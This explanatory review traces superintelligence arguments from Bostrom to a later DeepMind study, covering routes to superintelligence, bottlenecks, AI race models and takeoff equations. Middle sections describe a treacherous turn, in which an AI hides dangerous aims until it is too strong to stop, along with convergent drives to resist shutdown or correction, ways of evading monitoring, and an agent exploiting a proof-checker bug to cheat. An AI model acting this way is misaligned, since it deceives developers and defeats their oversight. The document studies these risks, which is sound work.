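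A member of the reading group rewrote I. J. Good's argument with people in place of machines: an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and so on. The logic is about as good as the original's. But even if the laboratory work took no time, each new generation of human researchers would need about twenty years to grow up, so this intelligence explosion would be very slow.

Bostrom still found this the most attractive route, as a preparation for AI. He accepted that more intelligent people would build superhuman machines sooner, but thought it better on balance for more competent people to oversee the change. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) expressed more doubt. More intelligent people might be wiser and so more likely to get Friendly AI right, but they might also speed up AGI more than safety work, because AGI research is easier to divide among many people. Whether this route would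 help depends on whether the ability that IQ tests measure brings better judgement about dangerous projects. The reading group listed this among the questions that needed research.

### Brain–computer interfaces and networks

Bostrom thought brain implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence, though people sometimes suggest they could give their users perfect memory or instant arithmetic. Surgery carries serious health risks, and a healthy person can already get information from a computer quickly by looking at a screen. Even with a faster connection, the brain's own processing would probably remain the bottleneck. One person also couldn't download another's knowledge like a file, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

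A commenter on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* was more optimistic, and expected treatments for blindness and mental illness to lead naturally to enhancements for healthy people. So far the progress has been mostly medical. By 2014 implants could relieve Parkinson's disease and help patients control robot arms. In 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink gave its first implant to a paralysed man, who used it to control a computer. The implant greatly benefits a patient like him, but it restores an ability most people already have.

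Networks and organisations might become superintelligent as a whole even if no individual member did. Bostrom thought this could come about through better communication, incentives that reward members for useful work, less bureaucratic failure, and better ways to combine what different people know. He considered the internet a candidate for this kind of superintelligence. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, he expected improved networks to help mainly by speeding up work on AI and brain emulation, and thought biological enhancement might reach a weak form of superintelligence on its own.

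One member of the reading group doubted that organisations could become much more intelligent than they already were. Another answered that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of people with better and better AI tools. The first replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Developments since 2014 favour the first member. Companies are adding AI agents, and the gains grow with each new model even when the human staff and their procedures stay the same.

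### Fast, numerous or better

Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly more intelligent, with a gap roughly like the one between people and other animals.

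Speed and numbers can partly substitute for each other. A thousand human-level AI systems, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 person-years of work in one year. Ten thousand experts would need ten years to do the same, which is about the scale the DeepMind study uses to define superintelligence. The comparison fails when the work can't be divided into parts, depends on slow physical processes such as cell growth, or requires an idea that no human-level mind would have, however many tried.

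Bostrom thought any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. The form might therefore make little difference to what a superintelligence could achieve in the long run, but early on it would matter to the people trying to supervise one. They could check a fast system's reasoning if they had enough time, and inspect samples of a large group's work, but they might not understand the arguments of a qualitatively smarter system.

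### Four routes onward from AGI

In the DeepMind study, Genewein and colleagues start from a later point than Bostrom did, because they assume that human-level AGI already exists and ask how AI could advance from there. They describe four routes, which developers can follow at the same time and which may reinforce one another.

The most familiar route is scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as these inputs grow. These patterns, called scaling laws, let them forecast a larger model's performance before they train it. Scaling can also mean running more copies of a model or giving each copy longer to think. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. They think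 the main question is whether developers can keep scaling for long enough.

New methods may be necessary if scaling falters. Some would extend current AI, for instance by letting models keep learning after training or plan with an internal model of the world. Others would replace it, perhaps with new kinds of hardware that imitate neurons more closely. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough even for AGI without additions, many of which researchers are already pursuing. They do not try to forecast replacements, which is sensible, since describing such a method in detail would require most of the work of discovering it.

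The route through collectives depends on how groups of AI agents work together. A group might resemble a company in which every employee is an AI system, or a market in which agents buy and sell services. Human managers need layers of hierarchy because they can talk to only a few people, but an AI chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee. However, a thousand copies of one model may lack the varied training and experience that people bring to a problem, and so may share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such copies gain from working together.

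Recursive improvement could work in three ways. AI systems might improve the code, chips and training methods that determine how well their successors learn. They might produce proofs, software tools and solved problems that later systems can use or learn from. Or they might specialise, which saves resources that the group can spend on more agents and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues compare these with genetic evolution, human culture and the division of labour. In recent history, human abilities grew mostly through culture and specialisation, because people could not easily change their genes. AI developers can change code in minutes, so the first mechanism may matter much more for AI. The strength of the whole loop still has to be estimated from models and measurements of AI research.

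### What ten billion times more compute would mean

Of these routes, only scaling has a long record that forecasters can extrapolate. The table shows the three yearly factors behind Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute, each extended over a decade.

| Source of growth | Each year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | × 1.5 | × 58 |
| Spending on hardware | × 2.5 | × 9,500 |
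| Efficiency of algorithms | × 3 | × 59,000 |
| All three together | × 11.25 | × 32 billion |

Even at the rounded rate of tenfold a year, a company that can run one copy of an AI system today could run more copies in ten years than there are people on Earth. The estimate fits the recent past fairly well, since the two hardware factors multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in computing power used for the largest training runs. The estimate for algorithms is less certain, and Genewein and colleagues cite one study that puts it at about six instead of three.

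The trend in spending cannot last ten years in any ordinary economy. An industry that spent $100 billion on hardware in the first year would have to spend about $950 trillion by the end, several times the world's current annual output. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if spending stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still make a fixed task at least four times cheaper every year, or about a million times over a decade. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if the best models stopped improving, almost anyone could eventually afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for now.

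None of this establishes how capable AI will become. Researchers measure the efficiency of algorithms by how much computing power it takes to match an earlier system's performance. For example, they have tracked the decline in computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. A discovery that makes it possible to match an old result with a third of the computing power may not improve the best new model as much as tripling its hardware would.

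The benefit of extra computing power also varies between problems. Chess programs get stronger with more of it, but only because programmers designed them to ignore most possible moves. One that tried to examine every possible game would still be hopeless with ten billion times the power. Genewein and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in effective compute could bring anything from linear to exponential progress in ability. More computing power makes superintelligence easier to build if somebody knows how to use it, but the calculation cannot show that anybody does.

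### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues discuss seven things that could slow or stop progress. Each bears on some routes more than others.

| Bottleneck | Routes it mainly affects | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Scaling | Simulations, practice, data that models generate |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Scaling, collectives, recursive improvement | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
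| Neural networks prove insufficient | Scaling | New methods |
| Research gets harder | New methods, recursive improvement | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| AI cannot form new concepts | Scaling | Learning directly from the world |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability | Scaling, recursive improvement | AI that helps with evaluation |
| People decide to slow down | All four | Economic and military competition |

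Data is a problem because models have grown faster than the supply of new human writing. By one estimate, developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Models can write unlimited new text, but models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output have stopped improving or become worse.

One possible way around a shortage of training data comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. In each position it made a quick guess at the best move, looked ahead to find a better one, and then trained itself to guess the better move next time. Developers can do something similar by giving a model longer to think, keeping its best answers and training the next model on them. Genewein and colleagues think such methods may make data a source of delay rather than a fundamental barrier. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can pick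 out the correct answers. It is much less clear for legal advice or research plans, which have no equivalent of the rules that determined whether AlphaZero had won. A developer who keeps bad answers will train the next model to repeat their mistakes.

Hardware limits go beyond the price of chips. Chips can sit idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or other chips, and this gets worse as models are spread over thousands of them. Doubling the number of chips then less than doubles the useful computing power. Data centres also need energy, land and water. Some have proposed putting them in orbit, though rocket launches could damage the ozone layer and add to the risk of collisions in space. These limits would hold back collectives as well as larger models, since a million agents need about a million times as much computing power as one.

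The claim that research gets harder has good historical support. Economists have estimated that sustaining the growth in chip density now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that an 18-fold increase in the number of AI systems doing research would take little more than a year if effective compute grew tenfold annually, or about two years if spending on hardware stayed flat. They therefore suggest that this bottleneck may be minor, but their reply accounts only for the thinking that research requires. The AI systems would also have to run experiments, which use the same scarce chips and are sometimes limited by the speed of physical processes.

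The possibility that AI cannot form new concepts is harder to assess. One of the study's authors, Alexander Lerchner, has argued that models inherit their concepts from human writing and cannot find new ones by computation alone. On this view, a model trained only on texts from before Isaac Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Recent successes in mathematics do not settle the question. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof, made with AI, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. People had posed the problem in human concepts, which fits Lerchner's view, but the proof may contain new ideas. Even if he is right about single systems, large groups of them might still surpass human organisations through speed and numbers.

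Evaluation may be the most serious practical obstacle to recursive improvement, because a self-improving system must be able to tell whether a change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical statements at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. An improvement process that relied on the checker's scores would have favoured the agents that cheated. Human experts could correct such errors as long as they can judge the work, but superhuman work may be too difficult or too plentiful for them to check.

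### How the list changed

The DeepMind study does not include brain emulation, biological enhancement or brain–computer interfaces among its routes. This is partly because Genewein and colleagues ask only what happens after AGI, so they had no reason to discuss ways of reaching superintelligence without it. AI progress has also made the biological routes look too slow. A child conceived through embryo selection in 2026 will turn twenty in 2047. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will have risen a thousandfold before that child starts school. Bostrom thought brain emulation might lead to superintelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues mention uploading human brains as something that even a superintelligence might not manage.

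The other two routes remain in a different form. Bostrom's single AI route has become three, now that developers have a working method whose limits they can study. His networks of people have become networks of AI agents, which are easier to copy and coordinate but may be harder for people to steer. The newer study also gives much more space to inputs that can run out and to the difficulty of testing a system that is better than its examiners.

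Bostrom hoped that people could become more competent before they built superintelligent machines, but none of the four newer routes includes that step. AI might still improve human judgement by giving better advice, as Solomonoff had proposed. This proposal has the same weakness as Good's plan, because people would have to decide whether the advice was good before it had improved their judgement.

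## How a working strategy can become a mistake, 2013–2016

Good judgement at one stage of AI development may not be enough at the next. Between 2013 and 2016, Bostrom and several collaborators described how competent developers with good intentions could cause a catastrophe. They might learn a true lesson from years of experience, then apply it to the first system for which it is false. They might see a danger clearly but cut their safety measures to stay ahead of a rival. Even if almost all of them rightly reject a dangerous step, one might overestimate its benefits and take it.

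### The treacherous turn

Bostrom presented the treacherous turn as a story in *Superintelligence*, and the passage also appeared separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. The story begins with AI systems that drive vehicles and operate military drones. A driverless truck crashes and a drone kills civilians, both because the AI made an error of judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for smarter systems. Developers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

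This conclusion is correct for the systems they have observed. Investment grows, scientists build careers on the technology, and people who keep predicting disaster lose credibility. Then a research group develops a more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent. The group releases it, and once it is too strong to stop, it starts to pursue its own aims at humanity's expense.

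Bostrom described a pivot point at which a strategy that has worked very well begins to backfire. In his story, the early accidents happened because the systems lacked skill, so greater skill prevented them. But greater skill makes an AI with the wrong aims more dangerous. The developers considered their data but misunderstood why the trend had held, and by then they had invested so much that stopping would have been very expensive.

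As an argument about developers, the story has five premises:

1. An AI system can be highly intelligent and have almost any aim.
2. Most aims give a system reasons to stay in operation, keep its aim and gain power.
3. A system that expects its developers to correct it or shut it down will achieve more of its aim by cooperating until it is strong enough to resist.
4. Developers judge a system mainly by its behaviour.
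5. A system may become strong enough that nobody can stop it.

The third premise requires the system to know that it has developers, care about results well into the future, and expect a better opportunity later. A system that cared only about finishing its current task would have nothing to gain by waiting.

The fifth premise depends on a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Without one, a system that turned against its developers would probably fail, and they could learn from the attempt. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain such an advantage by being first. This is most plausible if takeoff is fast. A project six months ahead of its rivals would complete a three-month takeoff before they began theirs. If takeoff lasted ten years, several projects would go through it at once, and each might help contain the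 others' systems.

### Aims, intelligence and power

The first two premises come from an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Its orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A system could have a great deal of this skill even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach.

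Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them. He accepted minor limits on which goals a system can have. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

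The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. A developer deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how often its training method produces minds with dangerous aims, which the thesis does not establish. Bostrom also pointed out that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen aim.

He called the second premise the instrumental convergence thesis. Different final aims can lead to the same intermediate ones, called convergent subgoals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will stop if somebody switches it off or gives it another aim, and it can calculate more digits with more computers. It therefore has reasons to protect itself, preserve its aim and acquire resources, even if it values none of these for their own sake. One exception is that a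 system might change its own aim so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

*Superintelligence 12*, the notes from another meeting of the online reading group, includes an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He thought people who imagine power-hungry machines are projecting the psychology of dominant male primates onto intelligence. Bostrom could accept that intelligence and desire are separate, which is nearly his own first premise. His argument doesn't require a machine to desire power, only to have an aim that power would help it achieve.

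A better reply is that a system might pursue its aim only up to a point. Bostrom doubted that modest aims would be safe. An AI told to make exactly ten paperclips could always use more resources to become slightly more certain of its count. One member of the reading group answered that people usually settle for good enough results and a sensibly designed AI would do the same. If the AI could stop once it was 95 percent certain, it would have no reason to build more infrastructure to check. The strength of the second premise therefore depends partly on whether developers can build systems that stop reliably. The argument from convergent subgoals does not settle this question.

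### Telling real safety from concealment

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new system has dangerous aims. If a dangerous system would fail one test in ten and a safe one would never fail, passing fifty tests would reduce that chance to less than 0.1 percent. But if a dangerous system would recognise the tests and pass all of them, passing fifty or even five thousand would leave the chance at 10 percent. The developer needs observations that are more likely from a safe system than from one that is concealing its aims.

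Concealment takes skill, so a weaker system might try to deceive its developers before it could do so competently. If developers tested often as capability increased and never caught a clumsy attempt, that would be some evidence of real safety. Bostrom used the term "conception of deception" for the point at which a system first realises that deception would help, and warned that the system might quickly hide this realisation. A large jump in capability between tests could also take a system past the clumsy stage undetected.

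Developers could also watch what a system does when it wrongly believes that nobody is watching or that it could get away with misbehaving. A member of the reading group suggested placing an AI inside several nested simulations, so that it would never know when it had reached the real world. Another thought the AI could tell by comparing the simulation's physics with what it knew of real physics. Such tests are informative only if the deception works, and more capable systems are harder to fool.

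Monitoring a system's internal processes would help if they revealed a plan that its behaviour did not. Bostrom replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI might expect such monitoring and adjust its thinking. Developers would have to test whether a system could do this. He also imagined an AI that misleads its engineers by malfunctioning on purpose, in a way that makes them trust the next system they build, because it expects that system to have a similar aim.

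In another version of the story, the AI conceals nothing at first. It aims to make the project's sponsor happy, and does so by giving useful answers and earning money. When it becomes more intelligent, it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this aim more reliably. Earlier tests for deception would correctly have found none. To catch the problem, developers would have to examine what the system would do with options it did not yet have.

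The legal scholar John Danaher made the main objection to the treacherous turn in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Some religious philosophers hold that apparently pointless suffering is not evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people cannot understand. Danaher argued that Bostrom treats an AI's good behaviour similarly, since it might always be part of a plan too subtle for people to detect. An AI might even pretend to be less intelligent than it is. If so, nobody could be sure that Google's self-driving car or Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz, was not already waiting for its opportunity.

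Danaher thought this could lead to either of two conclusions. If such suspicion is absurd, people should abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and continue with cautious testing. If it is reasonable, they should be even more worried than Bostrom and stop AI research altogether. But the suspicion need not apply equally to every system. A treacherous turn requires long-term planning and a good understanding of the developers, and engineers had strong reasons besides Watson's quiz performance to think it had neither. The objection has more force for systems that can plan and recognise a test, as some current models can. For those, Bostrom's argument gives developers good reason to discount good behaviour but does not specify by how much.

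### A race that nobody wants to lose

Developers who understood all this might still take the risk if they expected a rival to act first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

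The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means differences in ability matter more than the time a team can save by cutting safety.

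Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2. The result depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capabilities, including its own.** The equilibrium safety level is *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower, so both teams choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent. But a tenth of its wins would end in disaster, so its chance of success would fall to about 49 percent. The stronger team wins and there is no risk.
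- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, which is half its capability in this case. The teams choose 0.75 and 0.6. The stronger team wins with a 25 percent risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader chooses its lead divided by *e*, up to 1, which gives 0.3. It wins with a 70 percent risk of disaster.

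The leader takes so much risk in the last case because it knows how close its weaker rival is. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the weaker team could win by choosing any level below 0.2. The weaker team places no value on the leader's success, so it would prefer even a small chance of its own success. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the weaker team could at best tie by taking no precautions.

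Knowledge can also make a team safer. A leader that knew it was at least 1 ahead in capability could take every precaution without fear of losing. But when *µ* = 2, two teams drawn at random are that far apart only a quarter of the time, and the added risk in close races outweighs the safety gained in the others. The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas.

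| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk in this model, and so does making ability more important. More teams usually increase it. Knowing about rivals can be safer than knowing only about oneself when enmity and the importance of ability are both low, as in the last row. Complete ignorance is never worse than either, though no real team can choose to know nothing about itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

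Nobody in the model makes a mistake. A leader that runs a 70 percent risk knows the figure and has no better choice, given what its rival would do. But if the leader wrongly believed that it was only 0.1 ahead, it would lower its safety level from 0.3 to 0.1 and raise the risk to 90 percent. It would gain nothing from the extra risk, because it would have won at 0.3 anyway.

The most doubtful assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, argued that developers may need some kinds of safety to make AI effective. For example, a company cannot sell a coding agent that keeps deleting its customers' files. If precautions slowed the leader in the example only half as much, it could choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the risk would fall from 70 to 40 percent. This correction is important, but it applies only to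 precautions that also improve the product. Competition still discourages protection against rare disasters that customers do not foresee, especially if other people would bear most of the harm.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that later versions could include uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams, and choices that develop over time. The forum discussion added the idea of a government regulator. If the regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.6 in the example, the leader could choose 0.9, because its rival could no longer undercut it. A minimum standard might make the leader safer than the law required. The regulator would need to measure safety accurately and have authority over both teams, which is much harder if they are in different countries.

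Political scientists, including Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, have since studied more complicated races. A useful refinement measures competitive pressure by how much a little more effort increases a team's chance of winning. Pressure is low if the result depends mostly on luck or one team is far ahead, and high if the teams are level. Under enough pressure, teams may take excessive risks even when they endanger only themselves, much as bidders can overspend in an auction where the losers also pay.

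### The unilateralist's curse

A group can make a dangerous choice even when its members are not rivals. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered people who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. If any one of them can take a step alone, the person most optimistic about it decides for the whole group.

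Suppose five laboratories have each developed a similar AI model and could publish its weights. Each will publish if it believes this would benefit the world. Publishing would be harmful, with a true value of −1, but the laboratories have to estimate that value, and their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. The average is close to the true value and four of the five laboratories decide correctly, but the fifth publishes, and nobody can take the weights back.

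Bostrom and his co-authors assumed that each actor's error comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor would then wrongly see a step worth −1 as beneficial about 16 percent of the time. With *N* independent actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*, or about 50 percent for four actors, 58 percent for five and 97 percent for twenty. The group is therefore biased toward action even though no individual is, and the bias grows as more people join, even if they are careful and well-meaning.

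The same logic applies in reverse when a step requires everyone's agreement, because any member can block it. If five governments had to approve an AI treaty worth +1, and their estimates were as error-prone as before, at least one would reject it 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cited vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example, although they noted that national interests also explain many of these vetoes.

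"The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016) proposed a principle of conformity, under which people who can each act without the others' agreement should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias toward action. They can start by sharing evidence, but they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share. The group could also take a vote or let one member decide, as in this comparison for five actors.

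| How the group decides | Harmful step (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial step (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | almost 100% |
| One member decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

How the group chooses the member who decides hardly matters in the model. Bostrom and his co-authors gave the example of letting the tallest member decide, though they did not expect anyone to adopt that rule. A real precedent came in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year.

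People who cannot communicate can still correct for the curse. An actor's decision to go ahead matters only if everyone else has decided not to, and then its estimate of the action's value is the highest in the group and probably too high. For one set of assumptions, Bostrom and his co-authors calculated that two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 before acting, and four should require at least 1. With four actors, this threshold reduces the chance of taking a step worth −1 from 50 percent to 9 percent, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* points out that, among actors able to act alone, the curse affects only those who naively trust their own estimates.

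Bostrom and his co-authors raised the main objection themselves, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, lists other examples, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that fear of punishment and loyalty to friends already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule in favour of conformity would add to the problem.

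Bostrom and his co-authors replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They accepted that the curse might have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that Ellsberg and his colleagues probably did not share a view of the common good, so their disagreement was not the kind the model describes. The model does not fit AI companies either, because they disagree about values and also want to make money. If all the companies would profit from a release, a vote among them would not be a good test of whether it benefits everyone else.

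Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, considered the argument correct but asked how often it matters in practice. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for trials, which are meant to catch the dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for rare but extreme harms, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI would fall into all three categories. These criteria are a better guide than a general preference for conformity. Society can usually survive one eccentric's failed experiment and benefit from another's success, but it may not recover from a single mistaken release of a dangerous AI.

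The model also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If five laboratories hire from the same universities and rely on the same forecasts, they may all make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step would fall to 16 percent, but a majority vote would not reduce it further.

The curse can combine with a race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He had meant well, but his decision depended on a misjudgement of what a rival was doing.

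### Which technologies to develop first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. Suppose superintelligence is eight years away and a reliable way to control it is ten years away. If researchers make both arrive in half the time, there will still be a year in which people can build superintelligence but not control it. If they speed up only the control method and finish it in seven years, it will be ready a year before superintelligence arrives.

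This advice led Bostrom to doubt the value of faster computer hardware, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's notes on this part of the book. Better hardware would bring AI sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked. It might also create a hardware overhang, a large stock of computing power that the first capable AI program could use immediately, which would make takeoff faster. Cheap hardware would also help small projects compete, and Bostrom expected them to take less care over safety. He saw one possible benefit, since a faster takeoff would make a single actor more likely to end up in control and able to prevent further competition. On balance, he still thought faster hardware was bad.

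Bostrom's argument assumes that waiting is fairly safe. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, delaying AI for twenty years adds about 2 percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. The notes record that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, suggesting that waiting might be more dangerous than Bostrom thought. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations among an enormous number of stars, so something may usually destroy civilisations before they spread through space. An AI that destroyed its makers would probably spread through space and be visible, which suggests that the usual cause is something other than AI. A participant replied that an AI could wipe out a civilisation without leaving its planet.

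There is also a conflict over whose interests count. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to favour speed, since most of them will die within a century unless new technology saves them. But according to the notes, this person should become more cautious once there is a reasonable chance of greatly extending those lives, because people alive today would then have much more to lose in a catastrophe.

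Bostrom also considered whether to promote brain emulation in the hope that it would be safer than AI. An emulation might inherit human values and behave in ways people already understand. But human values are often not very good, and people would understand an emulation less well once they began to modify it. He also expected attempts at emulation to produce brain-inspired AI first, which would lack both an emulation's human character and the clear design of a well-understood program.

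Even if emulation succeeded, people would probably face a second transition when somebody built more advanced AI. Suppose that building AI directly carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, while emulation adds a 10 percent risk of its own but reduces the later risk from AI to 15 percent. The total risk with emulation is about 24 percent, so it looks like the better plan. But if half of all attempts at emulation lead instead to brain-inspired AI with a 40 percent risk, the overall risk rises to about 32 percent, which is worse than building AI directly. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Bostrom was reluctant to recommend a route that would be safer if it worked as intended.

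### Working with rivals

The race model and the unilateralist's curse both support the book's recommendation that developers collaborate. Teams that merge or share the benefits of success have less reason to cut back on safety, and teams that discuss a dangerous step beforehand are less likely to take it by mistake. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

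The two models seem to have opposite implications for sharing information. In many races, teams are safer if they know less about one another's capabilities, whereas pooling evidence is a good remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Developers could in principle share what they have learned about dangers while keeping their progress secret, but the same test result often reveals both. If a developer reports that its model can design a pathogen, rivals also learn how capable the model is. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledged that secrecy also makes trust harder to build, and that without trust the teams may be unable to reach an agreement to end the race.

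*International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early forum post, assumed that governments would eventually take over AI research and argued that they should cooperate. It recommended better treaties, better ways to verify them and stronger international institutions. In the comments, the writer suggested that two governments might reach an agreement more easily than many private companies would, because they could deal with each other repeatedly and punish cheating. Others doubted that anyone could verify such an agreement, since a secret project might need only a few programmers in a few rooms. That objection is weaker for systems that require enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

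The writer also worried that warning governments about an AI race might persuade them to start one. Before publishing, the writer asked for opinions in two private conversations, and the consensus was that sharing the post on that forum would do more good than harm. The consensus did not cover publicising the idea among governments, which the writer thought would need wider agreement first.

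## Critics of a sudden takeoff, 2014–2026

Bostrom's advice to work with rivals and develop protective technologies first helps only if developers have time to follow it. In *Superintelligence* he argued that they might have very little, and he built the argument on one equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is a system's intelligence, optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into improving it, and recalcitrance is its resistance to improvement. The equation is true by definition, since anything that slows progress can count as recalcitrance. Bostrom and his critics disagreed about how optimisation power and recalcitrance would change once AI did a large share of the work of improving the system.

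### What the equation implies

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) wrote optimisation power as *O* = *αI* + *β*, where *αI* is the system's own contribution and *β* is the work of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = (*αI* + *β*)/*k*. Each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one, so growth is exponential. A system that did all its own research (*β* = 0) would double its intelligence about every 0.69*k*/*α* units of time.

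Suppose instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = *k*/*I*. If the system does its own research, doubling its intelligence doubles the effort and halves the recalcitrance, which makes progress four times as fast. Then d*I*/d*t* = *αI*²/*k*, which is hyperbolic growth, as in Solomonoff's model.

Benthall was more interested in the possibility that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the system finds the easy improvements first. The extra effort would then only offset the extra difficulty, and growth would be linear. The table compares the three cases for a system that starts with an intelligence of 1, does all its own research and at first improves at a rate of 1 per year.

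| Years | Recalcitrance rises | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | no finite value |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | no finite value |

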